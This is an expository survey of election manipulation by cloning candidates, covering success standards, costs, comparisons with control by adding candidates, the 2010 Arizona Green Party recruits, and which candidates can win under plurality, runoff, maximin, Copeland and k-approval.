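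Random ordering means that each voter orders a block of clones independently, with every order equally likely. 0⁺-success requires only that the probability of success be above zero, or equivalently, that the manager would succeed if allowed to dictate every voter's order. (Elkind and colleagues called this "0-successful" in the first version of their work, a 2010 conference paper.) The probability can be tiny. For example, if c has one first-place vote and a has ten, replacing a with ten clones lets c tie for first only if each clone gets exactly one vote, which has a probability of 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800.

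An election authority might consider it unacceptable for a cloning to succeed under even one ordering, or it might tolerate a small enough probability of success. A very cautious manager would want 1-success, while a more practical one would settle for a high probability.

In the 16-voter election, c at least ties for first place if no clone gets more than 4 votes. The probability depends on the number of clones:

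| Clones of a and of b | Added candidates | Probability that c wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 2 each | 2 | 61% |
| 3 each | 4 | 90% |
| 4 each | 6 | 96% |

With two clones each, for example, six voters can choose between the clones of a in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and 50 of these give neither clone more than 4 votes. The same is true of b, so the probability that this happens for both is (50/64)², or 61%. The probability never reaches 100%, however many clones there are, because all six of a's supporters might prefer the same clone.

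Counting ties as wins makes a large difference here. With two clones each, c wins outright only if both pairs split 3–3, which has about a 10% chance of happening. If a fair draw among the tied candidates settled every tie, c would win about 32% of the time.

The assumption of random ordering matters even more. It is reasonable for clones whom voters can't tell apart, but a recruited clone is usually less well known than the original. If each of a's supporters has a 90% chance of putting the original a first, and likewise for b, the probability that two clones each are enough falls from 61% to about 1%.

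### Whose victory counts

In this model, the manager succeeds if any clone of the preferred candidate wins. Elkind and colleagues consider this natural when the clones represent one company or party, as with Coke Light and Coke Zero. It is less natural if the manager has persuaded an independent to run on a similar platform, because the manager's own candidate may then lose to the recruit.

One could instead require the original to win. Suppose the preferred candidate has k clones, including the original, and the probability that at least one of them wins is q. If the rule treats all candidates alike, swapping the names of two clones on every ballot also swaps their results. Since all orders are equally likely, every clone has the same probability of winning. If only one clone can win at a time, these probabilities add up to q, so the original wins with probability q/k. For example, if four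 clones together have an 80% chance of winning, the original has a 20% chance.

Elkind and colleagues conclude that under this stricter standard, a cloning can be 1-successful only if it leaves the preferred candidate uncloned. This is true if clones never tie with each other, but it fails in their own camera contest. When Sony enters a second model, its supporters approve both, so the two tie for first place under every ordering, and the original is certain to be a co-winner even though the manager has cloned it. If clones can tie, q/k is only a lower bound on the original's chance of winning or sharing first place.

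### Costs and budgets

The most general version of the model sets a price p(i, j) for the j-th copy of each candidate i. The first copy is the original and costs nothing, so three copies of candidate i cost p(i, 2) + p(i, 3). Prices can differ between candidates and can rise or fall with each copy, but after some number of copies every further one costs the same, so a finite table can hold all the prices. An infinite price means the manager can't clone that candidate at all, or can't make any more copies.

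The manager must then find a cloning that meets the chosen standard of success without exceeding the budget. Elkind and colleagues concentrate on two simple cases. Under zero cost, clones are free and unlimited, so the only question is whether cloning could work. Under unit cost, each added clone costs 1, so the budget limits the number of clones added.

In the 16-voter election, the cheapest 0⁺-successful cloning splits a and b into two clones each, which costs 2 under unit cost because each gets one added clone. A manager who wants a success probability of at least 80% needs a budget of 4. Under general prices, if the added clone of a costs 3 and that of b costs 5, 0⁺-success costs 8. If b can't be cloned, no budget is large enough, because b keeps all 6 votes.

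### When the newcomers are not clones

Two related problems also involve extra candidates, but neither requires them to resemble anyone already in the race.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced control by adding candidates in 1992. *Anyone but Him* defines the problem with a list of qualified candidates and a separate pool of possible "spoiler" candidates, where the voters' preferences over all of them are known. The person in charge of the election decides which spoilers to admit, aiming to make a chosen candidate the sole winner. In the destructive version, the aim is to prevent a particular candidate from being the sole winner.

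In the original problem, the chair could add any number of spoiler candidates from the pool. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) also considers a version that limits this number, which is closer to cloning under unit cost.

The other problem is to find the possible co-winners when new candidates join. In *New Candidates Welcome!*, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues (2011) consider decisions such as choosing a meeting time by email. After people have ranked the available times, a room becomes free and adds another option. Nobody yet knows how the voters will rank the new candidate, so it could end up anywhere on each ballot. An original candidate is a possible co-winner if some placement of a given number of new candidates would let it win or tie.

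The purpose of this problem is to identify candidates who can no longer win, so that a job applicant can look elsewhere or an organiser can release a time slot. It doesn't require anyone to be manipulating the election. Chevaleyre and colleagues don't ask whether a newcomer could win, because the answer is nearly always yes, since all the voters might rank the newcomer first.

The three problems compare as follows:

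| | Cloning | Control by adding candidates | Possible co-winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Copies of existing candidates | Members of a fixed pool | A given number of unknown newcomers |
| Their position on each ballot | Next to the original, in any order | Fixed and known in advance | Anywhere |
| What the manipulator chooses | Whom to clone and how often | Whom to admit | Nothing |
| Who has to win | The preferred candidate or one of its clones | The chosen original candidate | The original candidate in question |
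| Whether a tie is enough | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

The problem in which the newcomers are unknown allows the most freedom. Voters can rank newcomers exactly as they would rank clones, so if adding t clones can make c win under some ordering, c is also a possible co-winner with t newcomers. Chevaleyre and colleagues point out that the same applies to control, because a newcomer can also take the position of any spoiler in the pool.

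Neither cloning nor control by adding candidates is a special case of the other. A spoiler need not be ranked next to any particular candidate, so control allows additions that cloning does not. But each spoiler has a fixed position on every ballot, whereas the order of clones is open. Cloning, control and the newcomer problem also differ in computational difficulty. Cloning is easier than the newcomer problem under some voting rules and harder under others.

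### One newcomer or two clones

The 16-voter election shows how much the newcomers' freedom can matter. Suppose one newcomer, y, joins a, b and c and becomes the first choice of two of a's supporters and two of b's. All four candidates then tie for first place with 4 votes each, so one newcomer is enough to make c a possible co-winner.

Adding one clone is not enough. A clone of a can't take any votes from b, because b's supporters rank b above a and therefore above every clone of a. So b still has 6 votes and beats c. A second clone, this time of b, is needed to divide b's votes.

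| | a | b | c | Added candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original election | 6 | 6 | 4 | None |
| One newcomer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One added clone of a | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| One added clone each of a and b | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 and 3 |

Chevaleyre and colleagues give a simple test for newcomers under plurality. Write s(x) for the number of voters who rank x first in the original election. With k newcomers, c is a possible co-winner if and only if

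k · s(c) ≥ Σₓ max(0, s(x) − s(c)).

The right-hand side is the number of votes c's stronger rivals must lose in total. The left-hand side is the total number of votes the newcomers can receive without any of them overtaking c. In this example, both sides equal 4.

A clone takes votes only from the candidate it copies, so the manager must add at least one clone for each rival who is ahead of c, even if the lead is a single vote. Suppose c has 10 votes and ten rivals have 11 each. One new candidate could take a vote from every rival and produce a tie, but the manager would need ten clones to do the same.

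In control by adding candidates, whether the chair can make c win depends on who is in the pool. Suppose the pool for the 16-voter election contains d, whom three of a's supporters would rank first, and e, whom three of b's would. If the chair admits both, c has 4 votes and every other candidate has 3, so c wins. If the chair admits only one, either a or b still has 6 votes and beats c. If d would also take two votes from c, admitting both would leave c with 2 votes and d with 5, and the chair can't persuade those two voters to rank d lower.

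Unknown newcomers do not always have an advantage over clones. Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that, under the Borda rule, a newcomer helps a candidate c most when it is ranked directly below c on every ballot, which is also where c would want its own clone.

In one published example using the Borda count, three voters rank the candidates b, a, c, d and a fourth ranks them d, a, c, b. Candidate b has 9 points and a has 8. If a new candidate enters directly below a on all four ballots, a and b tie with 12 points each. A new candidate less similar to a could not help a any more than this.

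### Why clones are easier to predict

Elkind and colleagues argue that cloning has a practical advantage over introducing a new candidate. A manager who brings in someone new has to find out how voters would rank that person or risk being wrong. The effect of a clone is much easier to predict, because the manager already knows roughly where each voter will rank it.

In an election with three candidates, a, b and c, a newcomer could take any of four positions on a ballot, but a clone of a could take only two, directly above or directly below a. With 16 voters, there are 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible profiles with the newcomer and 2¹⁶ (65,536) with the clone. The clone's majority margins against b and c must equal a's, so the only unknown margin is between a and the clone.

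However, this advantage follows from the definition of a clone, and the manager must first find someone who fits that definition. Checking whether a recruit fits would require the same information about voters' rankings that the manager hoped to do without. The approach saves work only when there is an independent reason to expect voters to rank two candidates next to each other, such as a shared party label or nearly identical plans.

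### The Arizona recruits of 2010

Elkind and colleagues use a case from Arizona to introduce how vote splitting can be exploited. The New York Times reported the case in 2010, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried the same text as *GOP recruits street people to run on Green ticket in Arizona*. Steve May, a Republican candidate and former state legislator, recruited drifters and homeless people in Tempe to run for the Green Party. They included Thomas Meadows, a tarot card reader who ran for state treasurer, and Anthony Goshorn, a pedicab driver who ran for the state Senate. May freely admitted that his recruits might take some support from the Democrats, but denied that they were fake candidates.

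The recruits needed very little support to get on the ballot, because a provision that applied only to the Green Party let some people become its nominees with a single write-in vote (Arizona Capitol Times, *Green Party 'sham' candidates to stay on ballot*, 2010). The party went to court to have the recruits removed, but failed. The judge acknowledged that they might not represent the Green platform, but said this happens all the time in every party (Fischer 2010, Arizona Public Radio). Some of the recruits, including Meadows and Goshorn, testified that Republicans had given them the idea of running. They denied entering the race to draw votes from Democrats (Associated Press 2010).

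The recruits were probably not clones of the Democratic candidates, because that would mean no voter ranked anyone else between a recruit and the Democrat. Goshorn opposed higher taxes and wanted God in the classroom, so some voters would probably have placed him closer to the Republican than to the Democrat. Others may have preferred any established politician to a recruit with no experience.

The Arizona Secretary of State's *State of Arizona Official Canvass* (2010) shows how many votes they received:

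| Candidate's party | State treasurer | State Senate, district 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 859,672 | 18,827 |
| Democrat | 685,865 | 21,783 |
| Libertarian | 66,166 | 1,277 |
| Green (recruit) | 46,115 | 784 |

If Meadows and the Democrat had been clones whom voters ordered at random, each would have received about half of their combined 731,980 votes. Meadows received 6%, and Goshorn received 3.5% of the combined vote in his race. These figures contradict the assumption of random ordering. The candidates could still have been clones, because the ballots recorded only first choices and one clone can be far more popular than another.

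The recruits did not change the result of either race. The Republican would have won the treasurer's race by more than 127,000 votes even if all of Meadows's voters had chosen the Democrat, and the Democrat won the Senate race despite Goshorn.

A third race gives some support to the idea that a party label can create clones. Two Green candidates, Benjamin Pearcy and Theodore Gomez, ran for the two open seats on the state's utilities commission and received 47,121 and 42,645 votes. One would expect such similar totals if many voters knew little about either man and went by the party name. But that would make Pearcy and Gomez clones of each other, not of the Democrats whose votes the recruits were supposed to take.

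The objection that real recruits are not clones probably holds in the Arizona case. Control by adding candidates describes it better, since May chose from a pool of willing outsiders. But that model also assumes that he knew how every voter would rank them, and nobody recruiting unknown candidates on a street in Tempe could have known that.

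## Who can win with unlimited clones in the most favourable order

Suppose a manager could make as many perfect clones as needed, at no cost, and tell every voter how to rank them. A candidate who can't win under these conditions can't win through cloning at all. The question is therefore which candidates have a 0⁺-successful cloning under zero cost.

If a rule is independent of clones, cloning can't bring victory to anyone who was not already winning. Under the other rules, the limit varies a great deal. Elkind and colleagues worked it out for the following rules, always for a candidate c who is not winning already:

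| Rule | When cloning can make c or one of its clones a co-winner |
|---|---|
| Plurality | At least one voter ranks c first |
| Plurality with runoff | At least two voters rank c first, or one does and c can beat or tie a suitable opponent |
| Maximin | No rival is preferred to c by every voter |
| Copeland, odd number of voters | c is in the uncovered set |
| Copeland, even number of voters | c is in the uncovered set and a system of inequalities has a solution |
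| k-approval, k at least 2 | No simple condition; deciding is NP-hard |

Borda has the same condition as maximin, and under veto cloning can elect anyone.

### Plurality

Suppose c has 3 first-place votes, a has 8 and b has 5. The manager replaces a with three clones and splits a's votes 3–3–2 among them, then replaces b with two clones and splits b's votes 3–2. No candidate now has more than 3 votes, so c ties for first place.

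The manager can make c win whenever at least one voter ranks c first. Let s(x) be the number of voters who rank x first. The manager replaces each rival a who is ahead of c with s(a)/s(c) clones, rounded up. The voters who rank a first divide into groups of at most s(c), and each group ranks a different clone first. The condition is also necessary. If nobody ranks c first, every ballot ranks the clones of some rival above every clone of c, so no clone of c is ranked first.

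This is a very weak requirement. Even Anthony Goshorn, who came last in his Arizona Senate race, would have won against 28 Democrats, 25 Republicans and two Libertarians if each party's voters had divided evenly among its candidates.

Counting ties as wins matters most for candidates with a single first place. Such a candidate can't win outright against rivals who also have votes, because every other ballot gives somebody a vote. A candidate c with two or more first places can win outright if the manager makes enough clones for every other vote to go to a different clone.

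With enough clones, the manager has a good chance even if voters order them at random. In the 16-voter example with 3, 8 and 5 votes, three clones of a and two of b succeed with a probability of only 16%, but ten clones of a and six of b raise this above 90%. Elkind and colleagues prove that cloning can reach any probability below 1, but never 1, for every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first. Their proof uses enough clones to make it likely that no new clone gets more than one vote, which is more than the manager needs. For a 90% chance in this example, the proof would use 560 clones of a and 200 of b.

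### Plurality with runoff

In a runoff, c has to get into the final and then win it. There are two ways to arrange this, which give the two cases of the condition:

- **At least two voters rank c first.** The manager splits c into two clones and gives each at least one first place. Each rival is split into as many clones as it has first places, so that none of them has more than one. Both clones of c can then reach the final, where one of them must win.
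- **Exactly one voter ranks c first.** Two clones of c can't both have votes, so c needs an opponent it can handle. Some rival w must have at least one first place and must not beat c head to head. The manager splits the rivals as before and leaves c alone, and c can then meet a clone of w in the final.

In an example of the second case, three voters rank the candidates a, c, w; one ranks them c, a, w; and one ranks them w, c, a. Candidate a reaches the final with 3 first places and beats either opponent. If the manager replaces a with three clones that get one first place each, all five candidates tie. The final can then be between c and w, and c wins it by 4 votes to 1.

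To see why the condition is necessary, suppose first that nobody ranks c first. If two or more candidates have first places after the cloning, both finalists will be candidates with first places, so c is excluded. If one candidate has all the first places, c may reach the final, but every voter prefers the opponent. Now suppose that c has one first place and loses to every rival who has any. Only one candidate among c and its clones can get that vote, and in the final it would have to face one of those rivals or their clones, and would lose.

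The second example depends heavily on how ties are broken. Five candidates tie for two places in the final, and c wins only if the tie-break selects c and w. If officials drew the finalists at random, this would happen one time in ten. The general method has the same weakness. It is the same whichever candidate the manager favours, and it makes every eligible candidate a co-winner at once. Elkind and colleagues call the method degenerate for this reason, and note that making c the only winner may need a more sophisticated method.

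Their example with 17 voters is more troubling, because it does not need a tie for a place in the final:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | c, a, b, d |
| 3 | a, b, d, c |
| 3 | b, a, d, c |
| 3 | d, a, b, c |

Eight of the 17 voters rank c first and the other nine rank c last, so c reaches the final but loses 9 to 8 to any opponent. If the manager splits c into two clones and each receives 4 votes, both clones reach the final, since no other candidate has more than 3. One of the clones then wins, although a majority of voters rank both below all the other candidates.

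This needs only one added candidate, but it depends on how c's supporters order the two clones. If each supporter orders them at random, the probability of an even split is 27%. A split of 5 to 3 can also succeed, because the weaker clone then ties with a, b and d for second place. Counting such ties as success raises the probability of success to 71%.

In the first version of their work, from 2010, Elkind and colleagues wrongly stated that, under this rule, cloning could not help a candidate c who loses every head-to-head contest. They reasoned that cloning doesn't change who would beat whom in the final. That is true if c faces a rival there, but two clones of c can take both places in the final. A referee supplied the 17-voter example, and the later version corrects the theorem.

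As with plurality, cloning can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 for every candidate who meets the condition. It can't guarantee success, because the result doesn't change if all voters order the clones identically.

### Maximin and cycles among clones

Under maximin, which scores a candidate by their votes in their worst head-to-head contest, cloning c never raises its score. The manager must therefore clone the rivals who are ahead of c and lower their scores by making the clones lose badly to one another, as in Tideman's 27-voter profile.

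Slinko, Faliszewski and Elkind (2010), in *Manipulation by Cloning Candidates*, give an example with nine voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, c, b |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 1 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |
| 1 | c, b, a |

Candidate a beats both b and c by 5 votes to 4, so a is the Condorcet winner and wins with a score of 5. Candidates b and c each have a score of 4. The manager replaces a with three clones, and groups of three voters order them as follows:

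- a₁, a₂, a₃
- a₂, a₃, a₁
- a₃, a₁, a₂

Six voters now prefer a₁ to a₂, six prefer a₂ to a₃, and six prefer a₃ to a₁. Each clone gets only 3 votes in its worst contest, so b and c tie for first place with 4. Maximin always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but after the cloning there isn't, because every clone of a loses to another clone.

A longer cycle lowers the scores further. With n voters and n clones, the first voter ranks the clones in order. The second voter starts with the second clone and puts the first at the end, the third starts with the third clone, and so on. Each clone then loses to the one before it on every ballot except one, which reduces its score to 1. If c is Pareto undominated, at least one voter prefers it to any given rival, so c's score is at least 1. Cloning every higher-scoring rival this way makes c a co-winner.

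If every voter prefers some candidate a to c, cloning cannot make c win. Every clone of a remains above every clone of c on every ballot, so each clone of c has a score of 0. The candidate at the top of the first voter's ballot gets at least one vote in every contest, so it has a higher score.

Maximin is therefore about as vulnerable as plurality when the manager dictates the order. This is compatible with Tideman's view that its failures are extremely improbable, because he was asking how often clones cause trouble, not whether a manager who controls their order could cause it. Elkind and colleagues tested how often random orders would reduce every clone's score to 1. With five voters, one in a million trials succeeded with 20 clones and three in a million with 50. With seven voters, a million trials for each number of clones produced no successes. They conclude that even if enough clones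 could always achieve some fixed probability of success, the number needed would be astronomical.

These trials cover the hardest case, in which c's own score is 1. When the contest is closer, the manager needs much less. In the nine-voter example, c becomes a co-winner whenever no clone of a beats all the other clones. With three clones in random order, this happens with a probability of about 8%.

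Slinko and colleagues asked whether a manager could succeed under maximin with high probability, such as more than one half. The nine-voter example shows that this is possible. If voters rank the clones of a at random, the probability that one clone beats all the others falls towards zero as the number of clones grows, so c's chance of becoming a co-winner approaches 1. It never reaches 1, because the voters might all rank the clones in the same order, which would leave the top clone with a's original score.

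### Copeland with an odd number of voters

A Copeland score is wins minus losses, so each extra clone of a candidate x adds one point to the score of every candidate who beats x and subtracts one from the score of every candidate who loses to x.

When the number of voters is odd, no contest is tied, and one candidate covers another if it beats that candidate and everyone that candidate beats. So a candidate c is in the uncovered set if, for every rival x who beats c, some third candidate loses to c but beats x. Elkind and colleagues prove that cloning can help a candidate win exactly when that candidate is in this set.

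Take four candidates with the following head-to-head results:

- a beats b and c
- b beats c
- c beats d
- d beats a and b

Candidates a and d tie for first place with a score of 1, while b and c each have −1. Cloning can elect c but not b, despite their equal scores. Candidate a covers b, because a beats b and also beats c, the only candidate b beats. No candidate covers c, because c beats d, and d beats both a and b, the only candidates who beat c.

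The manager replaces c and d with three clones each:

| Candidate | Original score | Score after cloning |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | −1 | −1 |
| c | −1 | 1 or 3 for the best clone |
| d | 1 | −1 or 1 for the best clone |

Each clone of c loses to a and b but beats all three clones of d, which gives it 3 − 2 = 1 point against the other candidates. Among the clones of c, either one beats the other two and gains 2 points, or the three form a cycle and gain nothing, so the best clone has at least 1 point. Each clone of d beats a and b but loses to the three clones of c, which gives it −1 point, and it can gain at most 2 from the other clones of d, so it finishes with at most 1. Candidate a gains two points from the extra clones of c and loses two to those of d, so its score does not change. A clone of c is therefore a co-winner in every order, and if one clone of c beats the other two,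 it wins alone.

The general construction has the same two steps. With m candidates, the manager first replaces c with 2m + 1 clones. Each candidate whom c beats then loses 2m points. At least one clone scores no lower than c originally did, because the clones' wins and losses against each other balance out, so they can't all lose more often than they win. But each rival who beats c gains 2m points.

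To put c ahead of those rivals, the manager splits each candidate whom c beats into 4m + 1 clones. The best clone of c gains a point from each added clone. A rival who beats c loses to at least one of the candidates just cloned. For each such candidate, the rival loses 4m points to the added clones while c gains 4m, so the rival falls back by 8m points relative to c. This is more than enough to make up the lead that remained after the first step. The clones of the candidates whom c beats can gain points too, but no more than c does, and c was already ahead of them.

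Now suppose some candidate a covers c. Then a already has a higher score than c, and no cloning can close the gap:

- Cloning a candidate whom c beats gives c a point, but a beats that candidate too and also gains a point.
- Cloning a candidate who beats a takes a point from a, but that candidate also beats c, so c loses a point too.
- Cloning c gives its best clone at most one point for each added clone, and a gains exactly that many.
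- Cloning a takes one point from c for each added clone, and no clone of a can lose more than that.

For the rules discussed so far, success depended at least partly on how voters ordered the clones. But under Copeland with an odd number of voters, the order doesn't affect who can win. If any cloning can elect c under one ordering, some cloning can elect c under every ordering. The manager may need a different number of clones, but the same candidates can benefit under every standard of success.

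The condition also protects a Condorcet winner, who beats every other candidate and so covers them all. Under Copeland with an odd number of voters, cloning can't stop a Condorcet winner or one of its clones from winning, but under maximin it can.

### Copeland with an even number of voters

With an even number of voters, candidates can tie, and Holliday and Pacuit note that several non-equivalent definitions of the uncovered set are then in use. Elkind and colleagues adopt the one in which u covers c if u beats c, u beats everyone whom c beats, and everyone who beats u also beats c. So u does not cover c if some candidate beats u but only ties with c.

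A candidate whom another covers still can't win through cloning, for the same reasons as before. But being uncovered is no longer enough. Consider five candidates, a, b, c, u and w, with these results:

- a beats u
- u beats b and c
- b beats w
- w beats a and c

All other contests are tied. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any such pattern can come from real ballots. The scores are 1 for u and w, 0 for a and b, and −2 for c.

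No candidate covers c. Candidate u beats c, but a beats u and only ties with c. Likewise, w beats c, but b beats w and only ties with c. The manager could try to lower u's score by cloning a, but each extra clone takes a point from u and gives one to w, who beats a. Each clone of b takes a point from w and gives one to u. The combined score of u and w therefore never falls, and c never gains because c ties with both a and b.

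No other cloning helps c either. Each added clone of c gives c's best clone at most one point, but also gives one each to u and w. Each added clone of u or w takes a point from c, and the best clone of the copied candidate does no worse relative to c. Elkind and colleagues explain the example by saying that c's score stays negative. This isn't quite right, since with four clones of c in the same order, the top one would have a score of 1. But u and w would then each have 4, so c still couldn't win.

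A system of inequalities replaces the uncovered set. The set Z contains the rivals who cause difficulty, those who beat c and everyone whom c beats. The set Y contains the candidates who tie with c. Cloning c, or someone whom c beats, helps every member of Z as much as it helps c. Cloning someone who beats c lowers c's score at least as much as that of anyone in Z. Therefore, only clones of candidates in Y can close the gap between c and the members of Z, and the number of these clones does not affect c's score.

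Write q(y) for the number of clones that the manager adds for each y in Y. For each z in Z, these must satisfy

(sum of q(y) over the y who beat z) − (sum of q(y) over the y whom z beats) ≥ score(z) − score(c).

If whole numbers q(y) ≥ 0 satisfy all the inequalities, c can win. The manager first adds those clones, which brings everyone in Z level with c or below it. The manager then adds more clones of c, which all voters rank in the same order, and of the candidates c beats, so that none of the remaining rivals finishes ahead of c. If no such numbers exist, someone in Z always stays ahead of c.

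In the five-candidate example, Y consists of a and b, and Z of u and w. The inequalities are

- q(a) − q(b) ≥ 3, to bring u down
- q(b) − q(a) ≥ 3, to bring w down.

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 6, so there is no solution.

A simpler example does have one. Suppose a beats u, u beats c, and a ties with c. The scores are 1 for a, 0 for u and −1 for c. The only inequality is q(a) ≥ 1, so the manager adds one clone of a and lets the two clones tie with each other. The manager then replaces c with three clones in the same order on every ballot. The top clone of c beats the other two and loses to u, so it scores 1. Candidate u beats the three clones of c and loses to the two clones of a, so it also scores 1, as does each clone of a. The top clone of c is therefore a co-winner.

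Elkind and colleagues were unsure whether their inequalities lead to a polynomial-time test, because finding whole-number solutions to a system of inequalities is NP-hard in general. *The Complexity of Cloning Candidates in Multiwinner Elections* (Neveling and Rothe, 2020) extends the cloning model to committee elections but does not study Copeland.

This particular system turns out to be easy, however. Let k(y) = q(y) + 1 be the total number of clones of y. Let U be the set of candidates who beat c, and let r(z) be z's wins minus losses against the other members of U. Substituting these into the inequality and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives

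(sum of k(y) over the y who beat z) − (sum of k(y) over the y whom z beats) ≥ 1 + |U| + r(z).

Since z can lose to at most |U| − 1 other members of U, the right-hand side is at least 2. Multiplying all the k(y) in a solution by the same positive whole number therefore gives another solution, because the left-hand side grows in proportion and the right-hand side is a positive constant.

Linear programming can therefore be used to find a solution, possibly with fractions, in which every k(y) is at least 1. Multiplying by a common denominator then gives whole numbers. Linear programming takes polynomial time, so there is a fast test for whether free clones can elect c under the most favourable order. The test doesn't show whether they can do so under every order. Cloning c raises everyone in Z by one point per added clone, but without a favourable order it may raise the best clone of c by less.

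### k-approval

When k = 1, k-approval is the same as plurality, and cloning can make c win exactly when at least one voter ranks c first. When k is 2 or more, deciding whether cloning can make c win is NP-hard, even if clones are free and the manager chooses their order.

Under plurality, the clones of a can only take votes from one another, but under 2-approval, two clones of a at the top of a ballot fill both approved places and push out whoever was second. The manager can use this against a rival, but c can also lose support this way.

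If at least one voter ranks c first, the manager can avoid the difficulty by cloning every other candidate. With n voters, kn clones of each rival are enough for each clone to be approved by at most one voter. Cloning the rivals leaves c first in that voter's ranking, so c keeps at least one approval and becomes a co-winner.

A first place is not necessary, though. Nikon won the original camera contest without one, and cloning can produce similar victories. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, c, v, x and four rank them x, v, a, c. Under 2-approval, x and v win with 4 approvals each, against 3 for a and c. The manager replaces x with three clones, and the four voters who like x put the following pairs on top:

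- x₁ and x₂, on two of the ballots
- x₁ and x₃, on one ballot
- x₂ and x₃, on one ballot.

The clones push v off all four ballots and have 3, 3 and 2 approvals. Candidate c still has 3, so it is now a co-winner. If the manager had also cloned a, the clones of a could have pushed c off every ballot that supported c.

When nobody ranks c first, the manager has to find rivals whose clones will push out enough of the other rivals without pushing out c too often. Elkind and colleagues show that this can be as hard as the dominating set problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to decide, given a network of points and links and a number s, whether one can choose at most s points such that every other point is linked to at least one of them.

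Their proof turns any such network into an election with one candidate for each point. Take four points, a hub with links to three others, and let s = 1. Under 2-approval, the ballots include the following:

- For each point, one voter ranks that point first and c second. Cloning the point therefore costs c one approval.
- For each link, two voters rank one end first and the other second, and two voters do the reverse. Cloning either end therefore costs the other two approvals.
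- A candidate w is first on 59 ballots that have c second. The manager can't clone w, because c would lose nearly all its support.

Further ballots, on which the second approved place goes to unimportant candidates, bring the hub and the three outer points to 64 approvals each, c to 63 and w to 62. Since w is always first on the ballots that support it, clones of other candidates can't lower its total. Candidate c can therefore lose one approval and still tie with w, but it falls behind if it loses two, so the manager can clone only one point.

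| Candidate | Approvals before | After cloning the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 64 | At most 62 for each clone |
| Each outer point | 64 | 62 |
| c | 63 | 62 |
| w | 62 | 62 |

Cloning the hub works because it is linked to every other point. The manager replaces it with four clones and spreads its support so that none has more than 62 approvals. Cloning an outer point would fail because the other two outer points would keep all 64 approvals. If the four points formed a chain instead, no cloning could elect c, because no point would be linked to all the others.

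In larger networks, c starts s approvals ahead of w and loses one for each point that the manager clones, so the manager can clone at most s points. Any point that is neither cloned nor linked to a cloned point keeps its original lead over c, so the cloning succeeds exactly when the cloned points dominate the network. A fast test for whether c can win would therefore also solve the dominating set problem quickly. The same argument works for k greater than 2, with unimportant candidates filling the extra approved places.

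Requiring success under every order does not make the question easier. Elkind and colleagues prove this using exact cover, another NP-hard problem. The task in exact cover is to decide whether, given a list of items and a list of triples of those items, some of the triples together contain every item exactly once.

Suppose there are 12 items and six triples, so an exact cover would use four triples. In the corresponding 2-approval election, each item and each triple is a candidate. Each item has 42 approvals, c has 40 and another candidate, w, has 36. For each triple and each of its three items, six voters rank the triple first and the item second. For each triple, one more voter ranks the triple first and c second.

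If the manager replaces a triple with two clones, the clones fill both approved places on all these ballots, whichever comes first. Each of the triple's three items loses 6 approvals and c loses 1. Cloning four triples that cover all 12 items would bring every item and c down to 36 approvals, level with w. Cloning a fifth would put c below w. Cloning the items does not help, because voters might order the clones identically and leave the top one with all its approvals. So c can win under every order if and only if there is an exact cover.

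Neveling and Rothe find that the problem is also hard for committees elected by the bloc rule, under which each voter supports as many candidates as there are seats and those with the most support win. Deciding whether free clones could get a particular candidate or one of its clones onto the committee is NP-hard, whether they must succeed in every order or only in the most favourable one.

They also show that single transferable vote, which makes manipulation by cloning impossible when there is one seat, loses this protection when there are more. In their version of the rule, a candidate wins a seat when their first-place votes reach a quota. That number of the candidate's ballots is then removed from the count, and any surplus ballots pass to the next choice. If a manager splits a popular candidate into two clones, how voters order the clones can affect which ballots are removed and which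 remain to help someone else. With two seats, deciding whether such cloning could elect a particular candidate is NP-hard.

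## Who can win with unlimited clones whatever order voters choose

Voters usually order the clones without guidance from a campaign manager. The table shows which losing candidates can become co-winners when clones are still free and unlimited, comparing the results under the most favourable order, with high probability under random orders, and under every order.

| Rule | Under the most favourable order | With any chosen probability below 1 | Under every order |
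|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Those with at least one first place | The same | None |
| Plurality with runoff | Those with two first places, or one and a suitable opponent | The same | None |
| Maximin | Those who are Pareto undominated | The same | None |
| Borda | Those who are Pareto undominated | The same | Some, but it is NP-hard to decide which |
| Veto | All | All | All |

Under Copeland with an odd number of voters, the same candidates can win by all three standards. Under k-approval, the problems in the first and last columns are NP-hard.

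### Why three rules never give certainty

Under plurality, plurality with runoff or maximin, voters can defeat any cloning by all ranking each candidate's clones in the same order. The top clone then does exactly as well as the original, while the lower clones get no first places and a maximin score of 0. Elkind and colleagues conclude that under these three rules no cloning is 1-successful, meaning certain to succeed whatever order voters choose.

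The same holds for any rule that meets Goto's clone condition, under which a clone whom everyone ranks directly below the original changes nothing. Veto does not meet it because the lowest clone can take last places away from the other clones, and Borda does not because each lower clone gives a point to every candidate above it.

### How many clones plurality needs

Voters are unlikely to all rank the clones in the same order if they can't tell them apart. Under plurality, c is a co-winner if no rival's clone gets more than one first place, since c has at least one. Suppose a rival has s first places and the manager replaces it with k clones. Each of the s voters then puts one of the k clones first at random.

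1. There are s(s − 1)/2 pairs among these voters, and the two members of a pair choose the same clone with probability 1/k.
2. The probability that this happens for at least one pair is therefore at most s(s − 1)/(2k).
3. With m candidates, c has at most m − 1 rivals. If the risk from each is at most (1 − q)/(m − 1), the total risk is at most 1 − q.

The cloning therefore succeeds with probability at least q if each rival has

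k ≥ s(s − 1)/2 × (m − 1)/(1 − q)

clones. For a rival with 5 first places, three candidates and q = 0.9, there are 10 pairs and the second factor is 2/0.1 = 20, so 200 clones are enough. The exact probability that two of the five voters choose the same clone is then 4.9%, just under the permitted 5%.

Far fewer clones are enough if c has several first places. If c has three, a clone of the rival overtakes c only if at least four of the five voters choose that clone. With five clones, the risk is at most 4%.

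But extra clones may not help if voters favour the original. If each of the five voters has a 90% chance of putting the original first, the original gets 3 or fewer first places only 8% of the time, so c's chance can't exceed 8% no matter how many clones there are.

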